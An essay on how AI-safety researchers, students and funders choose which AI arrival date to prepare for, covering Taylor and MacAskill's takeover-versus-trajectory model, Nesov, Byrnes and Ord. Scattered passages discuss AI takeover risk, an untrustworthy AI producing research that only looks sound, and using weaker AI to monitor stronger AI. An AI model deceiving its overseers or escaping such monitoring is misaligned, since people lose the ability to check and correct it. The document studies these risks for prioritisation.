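A 21-year-old and a senior civil servant can agree on how likely AI is to arrive by any given date and still have good reason to prepare for different dates. The 21-year-old may run a research group or a government office in fifteen years, but in two years she will probably have a junior job at most. The civil servant can influence policy this year and, if AI arrives late, may have retired by then.

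Suppose both of them think about starting direct work now or spending several years on training. The units are again invented.

| | Starting now, if AI comes early | Starting now, if AI comes late | Training first, if AI comes early | Training first, if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Senior civil servant | 10 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The student should start work now only if her credence in early AI is above 75%, while the threshold for the civil servant is about 17%. If both have a credence of 30%, the student should train and the civil servant should start work now, and neither choice implies a mistake about timelines.

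Connections, skills and citizenship matter as well as age. Someone with friends at AI companies can act sooner than someone whose friends are mostly talented undergraduates, though the second person may be an excellent recruiter. Delaney notes that people best suited to slow work, such as building a movement, have to rely on AI taking longer. Many government jobs are also closed to foreigners.

AI safety is also a young field, which affects the neglect argument. If most of its members could contribute much more in ten years than now, even less work will get done if AI arrives early than the number of researchers suggests. This gives more leverage to the few researchers who are already experienced, but does little for a student who can't yet do the missing work.

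A field therefore gains when its members specialise. Suppose that in a year the civil servant can do 10 units of work on early AI or 8 on late AI, and the student can do 1 or 5. If both divide their time equally, together they do 5.5 units on early AI and 6.5 on late AI. If the student works only on late AI and the civil servant spends 70% of his time on early AI and the rest on late AI, they do 7 units on early AI and 7.4 on late AI. They do more of both without changing their forecasts or working longer.

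The person who started the discussion of riskier projects wanted funders to consider the whole range of dates, but thought this was usually impractical for individuals, who should choose a year and try to have solved their part of the problem by then. This is reasonable as long as people base the year on what they are best placed to do, and different people choose different years. If everyone uses the same published median as a deadline, nobody will be preparing for earlier or later dates.

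### Leaving a degree

Students face the choice early, and a few have left university over it. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate estimated that about 10 students in Boston had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over three years, and expected many more to follow. The graduate also estimated that more than 100 students there were considering work in AI safety. These are one person's estimates from inside a close group of friends, so they are weak evidence of how common this is elsewhere.

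The graduate's median forecast for AGI fell from 20 years at the start of the degree to 3 in the final year, and later rose to 5. Each course takes up a larger share of a shorter career. At 2,000 hours a year, a 200-hour course takes up 0.25% of a 40-year career but 2% of a five-year one. The graduate avoided most time-consuming courses and designed a special degree that freed hundreds of hours for AI safety. The result was mostly satisfactory, but the graduate later regretted skipping some advanced statistics that turned out to be useful at work.

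When friends asked whether to drop out, the graduate replied, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate thought a full-time job in AI safety was a good enough reason, but a plan to study alone and look for work wasn't, because students can do both while enrolled and avoid a gap they would have to explain to employers. The graduate would probably have left by the third year, but was an international student and needed the degree to stay in the United States.

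Others gave similar advice. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, an undergraduate due to finish in 2028 was considering dropping out, partly because a doctorate would take until at least 2031 and one forecasting site gave 2030 as its median date for AGI. A respondent there strongly discouraged almost anyone from dropping out without an excellent alternative. The respondent also suspected that a degree might become more useful as a signal to employers, since AI would make it harder to tell applicants apart with work tests.

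In January 2023, a careers adviser used forecasts from the website Metaculus to calculate roughly whether a six-year PhD was worth the time. The forecasts implied a 41% chance that AGI would arrive more than six years later and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Assuming it hadn't, someone who spent six years doing nothing useful would keep 41/91, or about 45%, of the expected value of their career. The PhD would therefore be worth it if it made their later work a little over twice as good. The adviser didn't trust the forecasts enough to rely on this calculation, and thought that how well a particular PhD suits the person usually matters more.

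The calculation treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens. A reader objected that the field was probably growing by at least 40% a year. At that rate it would be about 7.5 times as large after six years, and one more person would matter less. But the calculation also counts the PhD itself as worthless, which is too harsh. Gleave argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that early-career researchers undervalue doctorates as training for leading research. He adds that most jobs in the field don't need one, and that someone who wants to be a strong engineer on a research team should join a good team instead.

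### Handing unfinished research to AI

These calculations all assume that a project is worth nothing if AI arrives before it is finished. Vladimir Nesov questioned this assumption in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). His examples were decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have beliefs and pursue goals. Human researchers might need decades to turn either into a practical way of making AI safe.

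Nesov argued that even someone who is sure that AI is close has a reason to spend the remaining time making a slow line of research clearer, because people don't need to finish it themselves. At some point AI systems will be able to do much of the research, and humans will have to tell them what to work on. A partly developed theory gives people something definite to ask for and makes progress easier to recognise. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about which ideas are promising.

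In a reply to the essay, Charbel-Raphaël accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but thought that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such work by about a factor of ten. The work also takes time away from testing current models and from policy. The theory might be wrong, in which case passing it on could lead AI researchers in a bad direction. Theorists also have an obvious motive to believe an argument that lets them continue their current work.

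Even with that factor of ten, Nesov's argument matters a lot to people who think early AI is very likely. Suppose a slow project is worth 1 if AI comes late and 0.1 if it comes early. For someone who gives early AI a 50% chance, the possibility of handing the project over raises its value from 0.50 to 0.55, which will rarely change a decision. For someone who gives early AI a 90% chance, it nearly doubles the value, from 0.10 to 0.19, though a quick project worth 0.3 if AI comes early would still be better.

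Other readers of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* asked whether AI systems would take up long-horizon research at all. One expected the heads of AI companies to decide what their systems study, so research those leaders don't respect would be wasted. If so, theorists should try to get more people to agree on why their work matters, and leave projects that need a lot of engineering until AI has made engineering easy. Another replied that outsiders can direct AI systems themselves as long as at least one leading company sells access to its models. Outsiders might lose that ability if companies keep their best models or most of their computing power for their own research. A 90-day delay before outsiders get a new model matters little at an ordinary pace of progress, but if AI speeds up AI research, the model they get could be far behind what the companies are using.

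The most serious objection is that the AI may not be trustworthy. If people can't tell a good proof or theory from one that only looks good, handing the research to the AI leaves them dependent on the system they are trying to make safe. One reader concluded that humans should first work out how to check an approach and whether it could succeed. This gives a theorist with two years left a more definite task than getting as far as possible.

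### Leaving safety work until the end

Byrnes had argued in *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023) that people shouldn't put off research because AI might later do much of it. He used "endgame safety" to mean the work people do in the last moments before, or even after, they have AI that could escape control. Some of it is unavoidable, since nobody can check an AGI's code for bugs before the code exists.

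Byrnes objected to two conclusions that people might draw from this. The first was that AI should come sooner so that the important work can begin. He compared this to putting every safety researcher into hibernation and waking them some years later. They would do the final work either way, but would lose whatever they could have done in between. The second was that funders should save their money for the endgame, when researchers will know more about the systems.

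He agreed that later researchers will know more, but expected them to be extremely short of time, because someone less careful would probably release a dangerous system if they waited. Hiring more people can't make up for the lost time, as in Ord's argument about serial depth. New concepts may take years to develop and more years to win general agreement. Evolution and plate tectonics gained acceptance partly because a generation of opponents died. Tools also take time to build and test. Researchers may also find a failure they don't know how to fix, or one they can fix only by starting again with a different design.

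One critic doubted that anyone seriously held the first view as Byrnes had described it, and Byrnes revised the essay to include a better version. That version relied on the argument, which Kokotajlo had also made, that an earlier takeoff would probably be slower. Another reader gave a different reason to prefer an early endgame. If three companies had the best models and one of them cared mainly about safety, perhaps a third of automated research would be about safety. Two years later, there might be eight such companies, and the share might be an eighth. The reader admitted that this argument works only if the models can do useful safety research and aren't already dangerous.

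Byrnes's list also shows which kinds of slow work Nesov's argument covers. AI systems doing research could shorten the years people need to develop a theory, and perhaps the months they need to build tools. They would have much less effect on how quickly legislators, company boards and sceptical scientists change their minds. A theorist who expects such AI in two years can reasonably leave many of the proofs for it to finish, but has a strong reason to start explaining the theory to others now.

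## January 2026: counting the value of the future that is saved

Most arguments up to 2025 assumed that preventing an AI disaster was worth the same whenever AI arrived. Taylor and MacAskill dropped this assumption in a note that Forethought published on 22 January 2026. They argue that even if humanity keeps control of its AI systems, the future could turn out well or badly, and that the odds depend partly on when AI arrives. Someone choosing which arrival date to prepare for should therefore consider how good the future would be if disaster were avoided, as well as how much she could reduce the danger.

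### Three arrival dates

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which companies might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, the end of 2035 and the end of 2045. They expect an intelligence explosion to follow, a period in which AI systems improve very quickly because AI is doing the work of improving them.

If this happens by 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably be responsible. Progress would come mostly from better software and could be fast enough to give one company or government a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody else could resist whoever held it. The rest of the world would look much as it did in January 2026, with governments making little use of AI and no binding treaties on it.

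By 2035, AI at least as good as early 2026's would have been spreading through the economy for about a decade. The United States would probably still lead, but perhaps through different companies or a government project. China would have a substantial chance of being ahead. By 2045 the two countries would be about equally likely to lead, and the explosion would probably be slower than at either earlier date.

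### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Taylor and MacAskill divide the good that people can do into two parts:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in the future if there is no takeover × chance of no takeover

Research on keeping AI under control mainly has takeover impact. Work to stop someone from using AI to stage a coup, or to help societies reason well, mainly has trajectory impact. The newsletter version of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, has a formula that combines them for any one arrival date:

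gain = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

- Pb is the chance of avoiding takeover without the extra work, and Px is the chance with it.
- Kb is the value of the future without the extra work, if there is no takeover, and Kx is the value with it. The scale runs from 0, the value of the future after an AI takeover, to 1, the best future anyone could achieve.

Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% and a future without takeover is worth 0.20. Raising the chance to 81% adds 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. Raising the value to 0.21 instead adds 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008, four times as much. Trajectory work isn't necessarily four times as good, because one improvement may be much harder to achieve than the other.

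Each product contains a factor that the worker doesn't control. A safety researcher may help prevent an AI takeover only for a dictator to seize power later, and someone who improves institutions achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway. Both factors can change with the date.

### How waiting changes the world that survives

Taylor and MacAskill expect a later intelligence explosion to be slower, for two reasons. First, companies could speed up AI by automating software research, chip design or chip production. Software has the fastest feedback loop, and Taylor and MacAskill expect companies to automate the fastest loops first, so a later explosion would depend more on factories. Second, if each gain in intelligence is harder or more expensive than people expect, AI will arrive later and then improve more slowly.

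Kokotajlo had argued the opposite in 2020, because hardware accumulates while people wait for a new method. His argument fits a long delay that ends with one sudden insight, while theirs fits one in which progress is steady but difficult. Nobody can be sure which to expect.

A slower explosion gives governments and companies more warning, and more time to find solutions with AI systems that are still under control. Taylor and MacAskill think this helps most with dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid. They put catastrophes such as pandemics and wars first, then concentration of power, then damage to public reasoning, and last corruption of people's values.

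Longer timelines also give people more time to learn. The 2035 case allows eight more years of science, philosophy and research on institutions than the 2027 case, and the 2045 case allows eighteen. In the meantime, officials could use AI tools to make better decisions, but AI could also fill public debate with misinformation and help more people make biological weapons. Taylor and MacAskill weakly expect the benefits of AI's spread during this time to outweigh the harm.

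Some things get worse if superintelligence arrives later. The years just before it may carry an unusually high risk of engineered pandemics or war between great powers, and a later arrival means more of those years. China would also have more influence. American companies could lose their lead and the United States could lose its control of the supply of advanced chips, while China may be better at expanding factories quickly. Taylor and MacAskill count Chinese leadership as a loss mainly because they think it would make extreme concentration of power much more likely.

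### The estimate

To combine these effects, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that almost all the expected value of the future comes from the chance that it will be close to the best possible. They then listed four things that have to go right, assuming AI doesn't take over:

1. No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly all the world's resources in the next century.
2. No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war, causes extinction or does lasting damage to civilisation.
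3. Enough people with influence start with values that would become very good ones after careful reflection.
4. Those people do reflect well, and manage to bargain with people who want different things.

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying the four gives the value of the future. A fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future even if all this goes right, is set at 1 for every date. Any other constant would lower the values but not change how the dates compare.

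| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
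| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product of the four factors | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.0436 | 0.0681 | 0.0420 |

Most of the published values match the product of their factors, but Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14. With that correction, her 2035 future is worth 1.75 times her 2045 future, down from the published 1.93. MacAskill's ratio rises from 1.58 to 1.62. Both still rank 2035 first and 2045 last, though MacAskill's values for 2027 and 2045 are only 4% apart.

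In Taylor's first factor, the main source of danger shifts from the United States in 2027 to China in 2045. For 2027 she gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, with a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it gets one. She gives the United States an 85% chance, with a 22% risk of a coup. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.24, and about four-fifths of it comes from the United States. For 2045 she gives China a 50% chance and the United States 35%, with a coup risk of 7%. The total is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.07 = 0.27, slightly more than the 25% in her table, and over nine-tenths of it comes from China.

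Both authors judge the risk of extreme concentration under Chinese leadership to be 50%, without deriving the figure. If Taylor had used 25%, her first factor would have been 79% for 2027, 87% for 2035 and 85% for 2045, making 2045 safer than 2027 on this factor. Her overall ranking would have stayed the same, because her last two factors are much lower for 2045.

The second factor barely affects the result. MacAskill's figure falls from 98.5% to 95.5% over eighteen years, an extra risk of about 0.17% a year. Taylor notes that war may not become steadily more or less likely as takeoff slows. In a very fast takeoff, one side might win before the other realised it had a reason to fight, while a very slow takeoff leaves time for treaties.

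### Where the advantage of 2035 comes from

Taylor and MacAskill identify extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of the future in the 2027 case. But the first factor makes 2035 only 5% better than 2027 on Taylor's numbers and 8% better on MacAskill's. The third factor, good values, adds 14% for Taylor and 22% for MacAskill, and the fourth adds 10% and 21%. If the third and fourth factors were the same at both dates, the total advantage of 2035 would shrink to about 4% on Taylor's numbers and 6% on MacAskill's.

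This is surprising, given that they expected a slower takeoff to do least for people's values. Part of the explanation is that their definition of extreme concentration excludes control by 100 people, which would still be dangerous. MacAskill argues that the fewer people hold power, the smaller the chance that some of them have good enough values. Taylor also worries that people might hurriedly commit to values that aren't quite right if AI comes very soon.

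MacAskill's values for the future are about a quarter of Taylor's or less, mostly because of this third factor. He gives some weight to the idea that "good enough" is a narrow target that perhaps only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism (the view that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being overall) would reach. The difference in level doesn't affect which date either of them ranks first.

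They disagree more about how the fourth factor changes with time. Between 2027 and 2045, Taylor's figure falls from 50% to 40%, while MacAskill's rises from 34.5% to 40.1%. Taylor thinks AI-generated ideologies could change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse, and worries about this most in the 2045 case. MacAskill thinks an open society is generally better at letting the best ideas win, but he credits Taylor with the opposing argument that people might need a state that controls which ideas spread if persuasive AI makes public debate dangerous enough. That would be a point in favour of Chinese leadership. MacAskill felt "particularly un-confident" about this factor.

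Taylor describes her numbers for the last two factors as guesses she can't fully explain. Small changes to them would reverse the ranking. Raising her 2027 figures by eight percentage points each, to 65% and 58%, would give 2027 a value of 0.278, just above 2035.

The two authors wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They initially expected the future to be better the later AI arrived, because an intelligence explosion by 2027 seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely Chinese dominance becomes with time. They consider the idea of multiplying by the value of the future more important than the numbers.

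### What the ratios mean for a choice

By Taylor's published figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much if AI comes in 2035 as it is if AI comes in 2027. By MacAskill's, it is worth 1.54 times as much. A researcher who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case therefore has more leverage in the 2027 case only if she could lower the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's.

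Her credences matter as well. Writing p for each credence, she should favour the 2027 case if

risk reduction in 2027 / risk reduction in 2035 > 1.29 × p(2035) / p(2027)

with 1.54 in place of 1.29 for MacAskill. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, she needs to be about 2.6 or 3.1 times as effective in the early case. If she thinks it half as likely, 0.65 or 0.77 times is enough.

A change in her forecast could easily matter more than which of the two authors' numbers she uses. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubles its probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. If her credence in an early date doubled while her credence in 2035 stayed the same, the ratio she needs would halve.

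The earlier estimates of the leverage of early work were also much larger than 1.54. The Oxford medians of 2015 implied a leverage of 15 in the direct-work model, and the moderate guesses of 2022 implied between 5 and 32 for AI in five years compared with AI in twenty. Dividing even the lowest of these, 5, by 1.54 leaves more than 3. So for takeover work, counting the value of the future is likely to change the decision only for people who had a small advantage in the early case.

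### Which worlds need saving

The estimate describes the future that follows if AI doesn't take over, but a researcher's work matters only in worlds where AI would have taken over without her. Those worlds may be worse than average in other ways. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the future is worth 19% of the best possible and the risk of an existential catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, the future is worth 1% of the best possible and the risk is 38%. The average value is 10%.

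If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95% chance that she is in the badly run state. The future she saves is worth 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% of the best possible, about a fifth of the average.

This discount could differ between dates. Suppose a sudden explosion in 2027 is dangerous even for a well-run world, with a risk of 30% in the well-run state and 50% in the badly run one (both figures are invented). Preventing a catastrophe is then weaker evidence of being in the badly run state, and the saved future is worth about 7.8%. If the later case looked like the original example, the future saved by takeover work would be about four times as valuable in the early case as in the later one, more than enough to cancel the 1.54. Taylor and MacAskill's estimate doesn't include this effect, though Taylor makes a related adjustment. She reasons that coups and other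 catastrophes are harder to avoid in a fast takeoff, so people should raise their opinion of a society's competence more if it avoids them then than if it does so in a slower one.

Forethought also gives a reason to adjust in the opposite direction. If software can become far more efficient than it is now, AI may reach dangerous abilities faster, but the same computers could also support a much more valuable future. The worlds most in need of saving might therefore also have the most valuable futures. Forethought finds this argument weaker but accepts that the question is debatable.

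### Growth as a reason for both dates

Taylor and MacAskill also consider how much people could reduce the risk of takeover at each date. One reason they give for favoring later dates is that the community's resources grow. They think growth of 10% to 25% a year could plausibly continue for ten or twenty years, though the movement might also fizzle out or lose its original values.

| Growth per year | After 8 years (2035 instead of 2027) | After 18 years (2045 instead of 2027) |
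|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 times | 5.6 times |
| 25% | 6.0 times | 56 times |

The range comes from the effective altruism movement between 2015 and 2021. Its membership grew by 10% to 20% a year up to 2020. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that committed money grew by about 37% a year, to $46 billion, with much of the growth in 2020 and 2021. Forethought removed the $16.5 billion connected with FTX and got 24%. But a rise from $10 billion to the remaining $29.5 billion over six years is closer to 20% a year, which would give 4.3 times as much after eight years.

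Growth of this kind supports early dates in the neglect argument and later dates here, because the neglect argument concerns the value of one more researcher-year and this one concerns the whole field's chance of success. In the earlier example of a problem whose difficulty lay between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, a field that had done 100 researcher-years had a 25% chance of success. If its total work grows to 2.1 times its size, the chance rises to 33%, and if it grows to six times, to 44%. But one more researcher-year then adds only about half as much as before in the first case, and a sixth as much in the second.

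Someone deciding how to spend a year of her own work needs the second comparison. The first matters to someone who directs the whole community's resources, or whose own contribution will grow with the field, as in Cotton-Barratt's growth model.

Any one group also has fewer good opportunities left if governments and other donors have had years to notice the problem. The risk is probably lower at later dates too, so there is less of it to remove. However, as the S-curve showed, higher risk means more leverage only up to a point.

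### Researchers and funders

Taylor and MacAskill conclude that work on AI takeover risk probably has the most leverage if AI research is two to ten years from full automation. They advise researchers and policymakers who already know the field well to focus on timelines near the early end of this range, and funders to focus on the late end, around 2035.

Experienced researchers can start immediately, and many have contacts at the companies that would build early AI. If AI arrives in two years, there won't be time to train many more people like them. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that such people could reduce the risk by at least 30% to 50% more if AI arrives early than if it arrives late, which is enough to make up for the lower value of the future in the early case. They don't measure this, but the required advantage is modest for someone whose skills are already scarce.

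Money would be much less scarce if AI came by 2027. The community would be fairly rich, because some of its donors have invested in leading AI companies. But it would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new organisations could open and new researchers could learn the work. In 2021, donors gave only about $420 million a year out of the $46 billion that 80,000 Hours counted.

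A later date would give funders time to expand their grants gradually. If takeoff is slower, they may also have a long period when they can pay for human-level AI researchers that remain under control. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder can run as many copies as the budget allows, without finding and training each worker. Funders could usefully spend very large sums this way, provided that people can check the work.

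A donor can also invest money in 2026 and spend it in 2034, whereas a researcher can't save her working hours for later. At 8.5% a year, the long-run return on American shares that Cook used, $1 million becomes about $1.9 million in eight years. If the money available to the field grows by 10% a year, the donor's share of it falls by only about a tenth over that time. If it grows by 25% a year, the share falls by about two-thirds, which makes waiting much less attractive.

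The donor's choice of investments matters too. Shares in today's leading AI companies would probably do best if AI comes early, when money is hardest to spend. If AI comes late, a slump may have reduced their value, or other companies may have overtaken them. A donor saving for 2035 therefore has a reason to hold other assets as well.

The advice to funders applies most clearly to large fortunes. Someone with $100,000 to give won't run out of good projects to fund, and she can pay an experienced researcher's salary for a year, which buys the kind of work that is scarce in the early case.

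### Work on improving the future

For trajectory work, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend planning for dates more than ten years away, such as 2045, mainly because humanity is more likely to avoid takeover by then, so improvements to the future are less likely to be wasted. More people will have worked on safety, and they will know more. A slower takeoff would also make it easier to use trusted, weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones, help train them and protect critical computer systems from them.

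There is one notable reason to expect the risk to be higher at later dates. Today's AI systems learn from human writing and gain a deep understanding of human values, which may make them easier to train to act on those values than, say, a system that had learnt only by playing strategy games. AI will probably still be of this kind if it arrives early, but it may not be if it arrives late. Taylor and MacAskill still think the risk is quite likely to be lower at later dates.

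This matters more if early AI is more dangerous. If the chance of avoiding takeover is already 90% in the 2027 case, a later date can raise it to at most 100%, which would make trajectory work about 11% more valuable. If the chance is 50%, the work can become up to twice as valuable, and if it is 10%, up to ten times as valuable. Someone who thinks early AI is unlikely to take over therefore has little reason to prefer 2045 on these grounds.

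Taylor and MacAskill don't know whether people could do more to improve the future at later dates. Researchers would understand the problems better by then, since they have only begun to analyse some of the main ones in depth, such as AI-enabled coups, in the last few years. But the AI safety community would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one than over today's companies, which might at least listen to unusual concerns such as whether AI systems can suffer.

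Forethought had also expected work on improving the future to stay neglected for longer than work on survival, because most people don't want to die and will pay to avoid it as the danger becomes clearer. The American government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to lower the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points. Few people feel as strongly about who should own resources in other solar systems. The field of improving the future might therefore still be small in 2045, and one more person could make a large difference. New fields also take years to produce results, and Forethought considered this work comparatively more promising if AGI was at least three years away.

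The same essay estimated that work on improving the future was 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two differences roughly cancelled out. At least one researcher who expects AI soon doubts that work on improving the future deserves a large share of the field's effort, or that it has more leverage at later dates.

The general advice also leaves out large differences between projects. Preventing coups is trajectory work, yet on Taylor's figures the overall risk of an American coup is 0.85 × 0.22 = 19% in the 2027 case, 5.5% in the 2035 case and about 2.5% in the 2045 case. Suppose a project would cut this risk by a tenth in each case. Multiplying the reduction by her other three factors shows that the project adds 0.0052 to the value of the future in the 2027 case, 0.0019 in the 2035 case and 0.0005 in the 2045 case. Someone doing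 this work should lean towards the 2027 case unless they think humanity is nearly three times as likely to avoid takeover in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case, or ten times as likely in the 2045 case.

### Replies to the note

The replies on the Effective Altruism Forum did little to test the estimate. One reader thought the community gave far too little priority to medium and long timelines, perhaps because of social pressure, but offered no evidence. The reader hoped for a week of debate on a topic Ord had suggested, whether people were giving enough weight to longer timelines. The topic reached the final ten, but Tremlett (2026), in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, announced a different one for late March, whether AI going well for humans would also mean it goes well for other sentient beings.

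Delaney, who had commented on drafts of the note, gave the most substantial response. He wrote that the future might be better if AI came later, which is a reason to plan for late AI, but that the growing influence of autocracies is a reason to doubt this. He also thought that people who expected the Trump administration to ignore advice on AI safety might have more political success if AI came later. On balance he found the reasons to plan for early AI somewhat stronger, and he suggested planning for roughly the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. In the forecast by Kokotajlo that Ord discussed, which gives a 27% chance by 2028, that date would be around 2029.

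Delaney called this very simplistic, and said that in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across all dates. A reader of his essay suggested starting with a table that has a row for each kind of work, such as international agreements or movement building, a column for each range of dates, and a rough rating of high, medium or low leverage in each cell. On Taylor's numbers, preventing an American coup would get its highest rating in the 2027 column, even though the note's general advice for trajectory work is to focus on 2045.

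## Spring 2026: how far to trust one's own forecast

Taylor and MacAskill left readers to assign their own probabilities to each date, and well-informed people disagree about those. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought published on 19 March 2026, Ord argued that most people should accept that the date is very uncertain and plan for the whole range of credible dates, rather than try to decide who is right.

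### Why Ord's forecast is so wide

Ord gave two reasons against holding a narrow forecast. The first is that someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally clever and well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, although when equals disagree, the other person sees more clearly about half the time. The second is that most experts have wide distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. By March 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's earlier.

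Ord's median arrival date for transformative AI is 2038. The middle 80% of his probability runs from 3 to 100 years after he wrote, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance that such AI arrives within five years.

For many plans, the chance that AI arrives before a particular deadline is more useful than the median arrival date. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term, with 28% falling in the current term and 35% in the next. On those figures, there is a 72% chance that someone who hopes to advise the administration taking office in January 2029 will see it take office before the AI arrives, compared with 37% for someone training to advise the one taking office in 2033.

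One reader of the Forethought essay doubted that "transformative AI" refers to a single event. Ord's examples include AI that could take over the world and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and the reader thought these might happen years apart. Ord accepted that his definition was vague, but said he wanted to forecast the date by which people need to have made their contribution. A precise milestone, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, would need a second forecast of how it relates to that deadline. It might also depend on irrelevant details, such as which jobs the law reserves for humans.

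Ord expects the uncertainty about timelines to last until the predicted events arrive. By then, only the bluntest and least effective responses will still be possible, so waiting for experts to agree won't help.

### Hedging and betting

Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against early AI by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because it would arrive when the world is least prepared. He distinguishes this from betting on early AI, which means acting as if it will come soon. He thinks the world at large hedges too little, while the people who already work on AI safety hedge strongly and may have started betting on early AI.

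The break-even formula gives a rough boundary between a hedge and a bet. With logarithmic returns, the field should divide its effort between the cases in proportion to their weights. If the field gives a 20% credence to AI within five years and thinks early work has three times the leverage, early AI should get about 43% of the effort. Justifying 90% would take 36 times the leverage, which is above the high guess of 32 from 2022. At a 50% credence, 9 times the leverage would be enough. Two people can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same division of effort is a hedge or a bet.

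Nobody seems to know how the field divides its effort between short and long timelines. Ord said he wasn't sure, and his main evidence was that he saw many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones. This is weak evidence, since people may write more pleas for work they think the field is neglecting. Delaney suggested measuring how much effort goes to each range of dates.

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, replied to Ord that the field hedges badly against early AI. He thought it did too much research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), which is less likely to succeed if AI comes soon, and too little to delay AI. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) made a related complaint about problems that would remain even if alignment succeeded, including misuse, the welfare of AI systems and permanent mass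 unemployment. People usually respond to these with a research agenda, which assumes there will be time to carry it out. Dickens had seen almost no reports on how to solve such problems if AI came early, and the best answer he knew of was to pause AI development.

Dickens and Ord may both be right, because a field can talk constantly about early AI and still spend much of its time on research that would finish too late. Nesov's argument that AI systems could complete unfinished research is a partial answer to Dickens, but it holds only if people can trust those systems. If a pause is the best response to early AI, the simple weighting rule no longer applies, because a successful pause would change how likely each date is.

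### What would be different in 2035

If transformative AI arrives late, researchers will have more time, but the political and economic conditions will also be different. Ord expects that if it arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main techniques will probably be the same as in 2026. By 2035, a collapse in AI investment may have ruined some of today's leading companies. American limits on selling advanced chips to China will have given China 13 years of incentive to build its own chip industry. Unemployment may be above 10%, and voters may demand rules for AI that no politician would consider now.

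Ord thinks that anyone who gives late dates serious weight should therefore be more open to ideas that couldn't work in today's politics, be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is currently in charge, and spend less time following daily news about which company is ahead.

These changes could make it easier or harder to help. They give a researcher more reason to build skills that will be useful under many governments and companies. But as Ord's own idea of nearsightedness implies, they also make it hard to know today which specific projects will help in 2035.

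### A book that might come out too late

Ord used to think it was too late for him to write another book about existential risk. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for people to read it. But he gives transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He now thinks the argument against writing one is weaker than he had believed.

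If AI does arrive first, Toby Ord will wish he had done something else. But in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he called it a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret over the one that maximises impact.

The 80% does not account for how neglected AI safety is now. Ord accepts that direct work on AI safety is probably worth more now than it will be once the field has grown, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. The table compares a book with direct work that takes effect immediately. In the last column, direct work is worth twice as much now as in five years, a figure invented for illustration.

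| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value the book keeps | How many times better the book must be | The same, if direct work is worth twice as much now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 35% | 65% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 4 |

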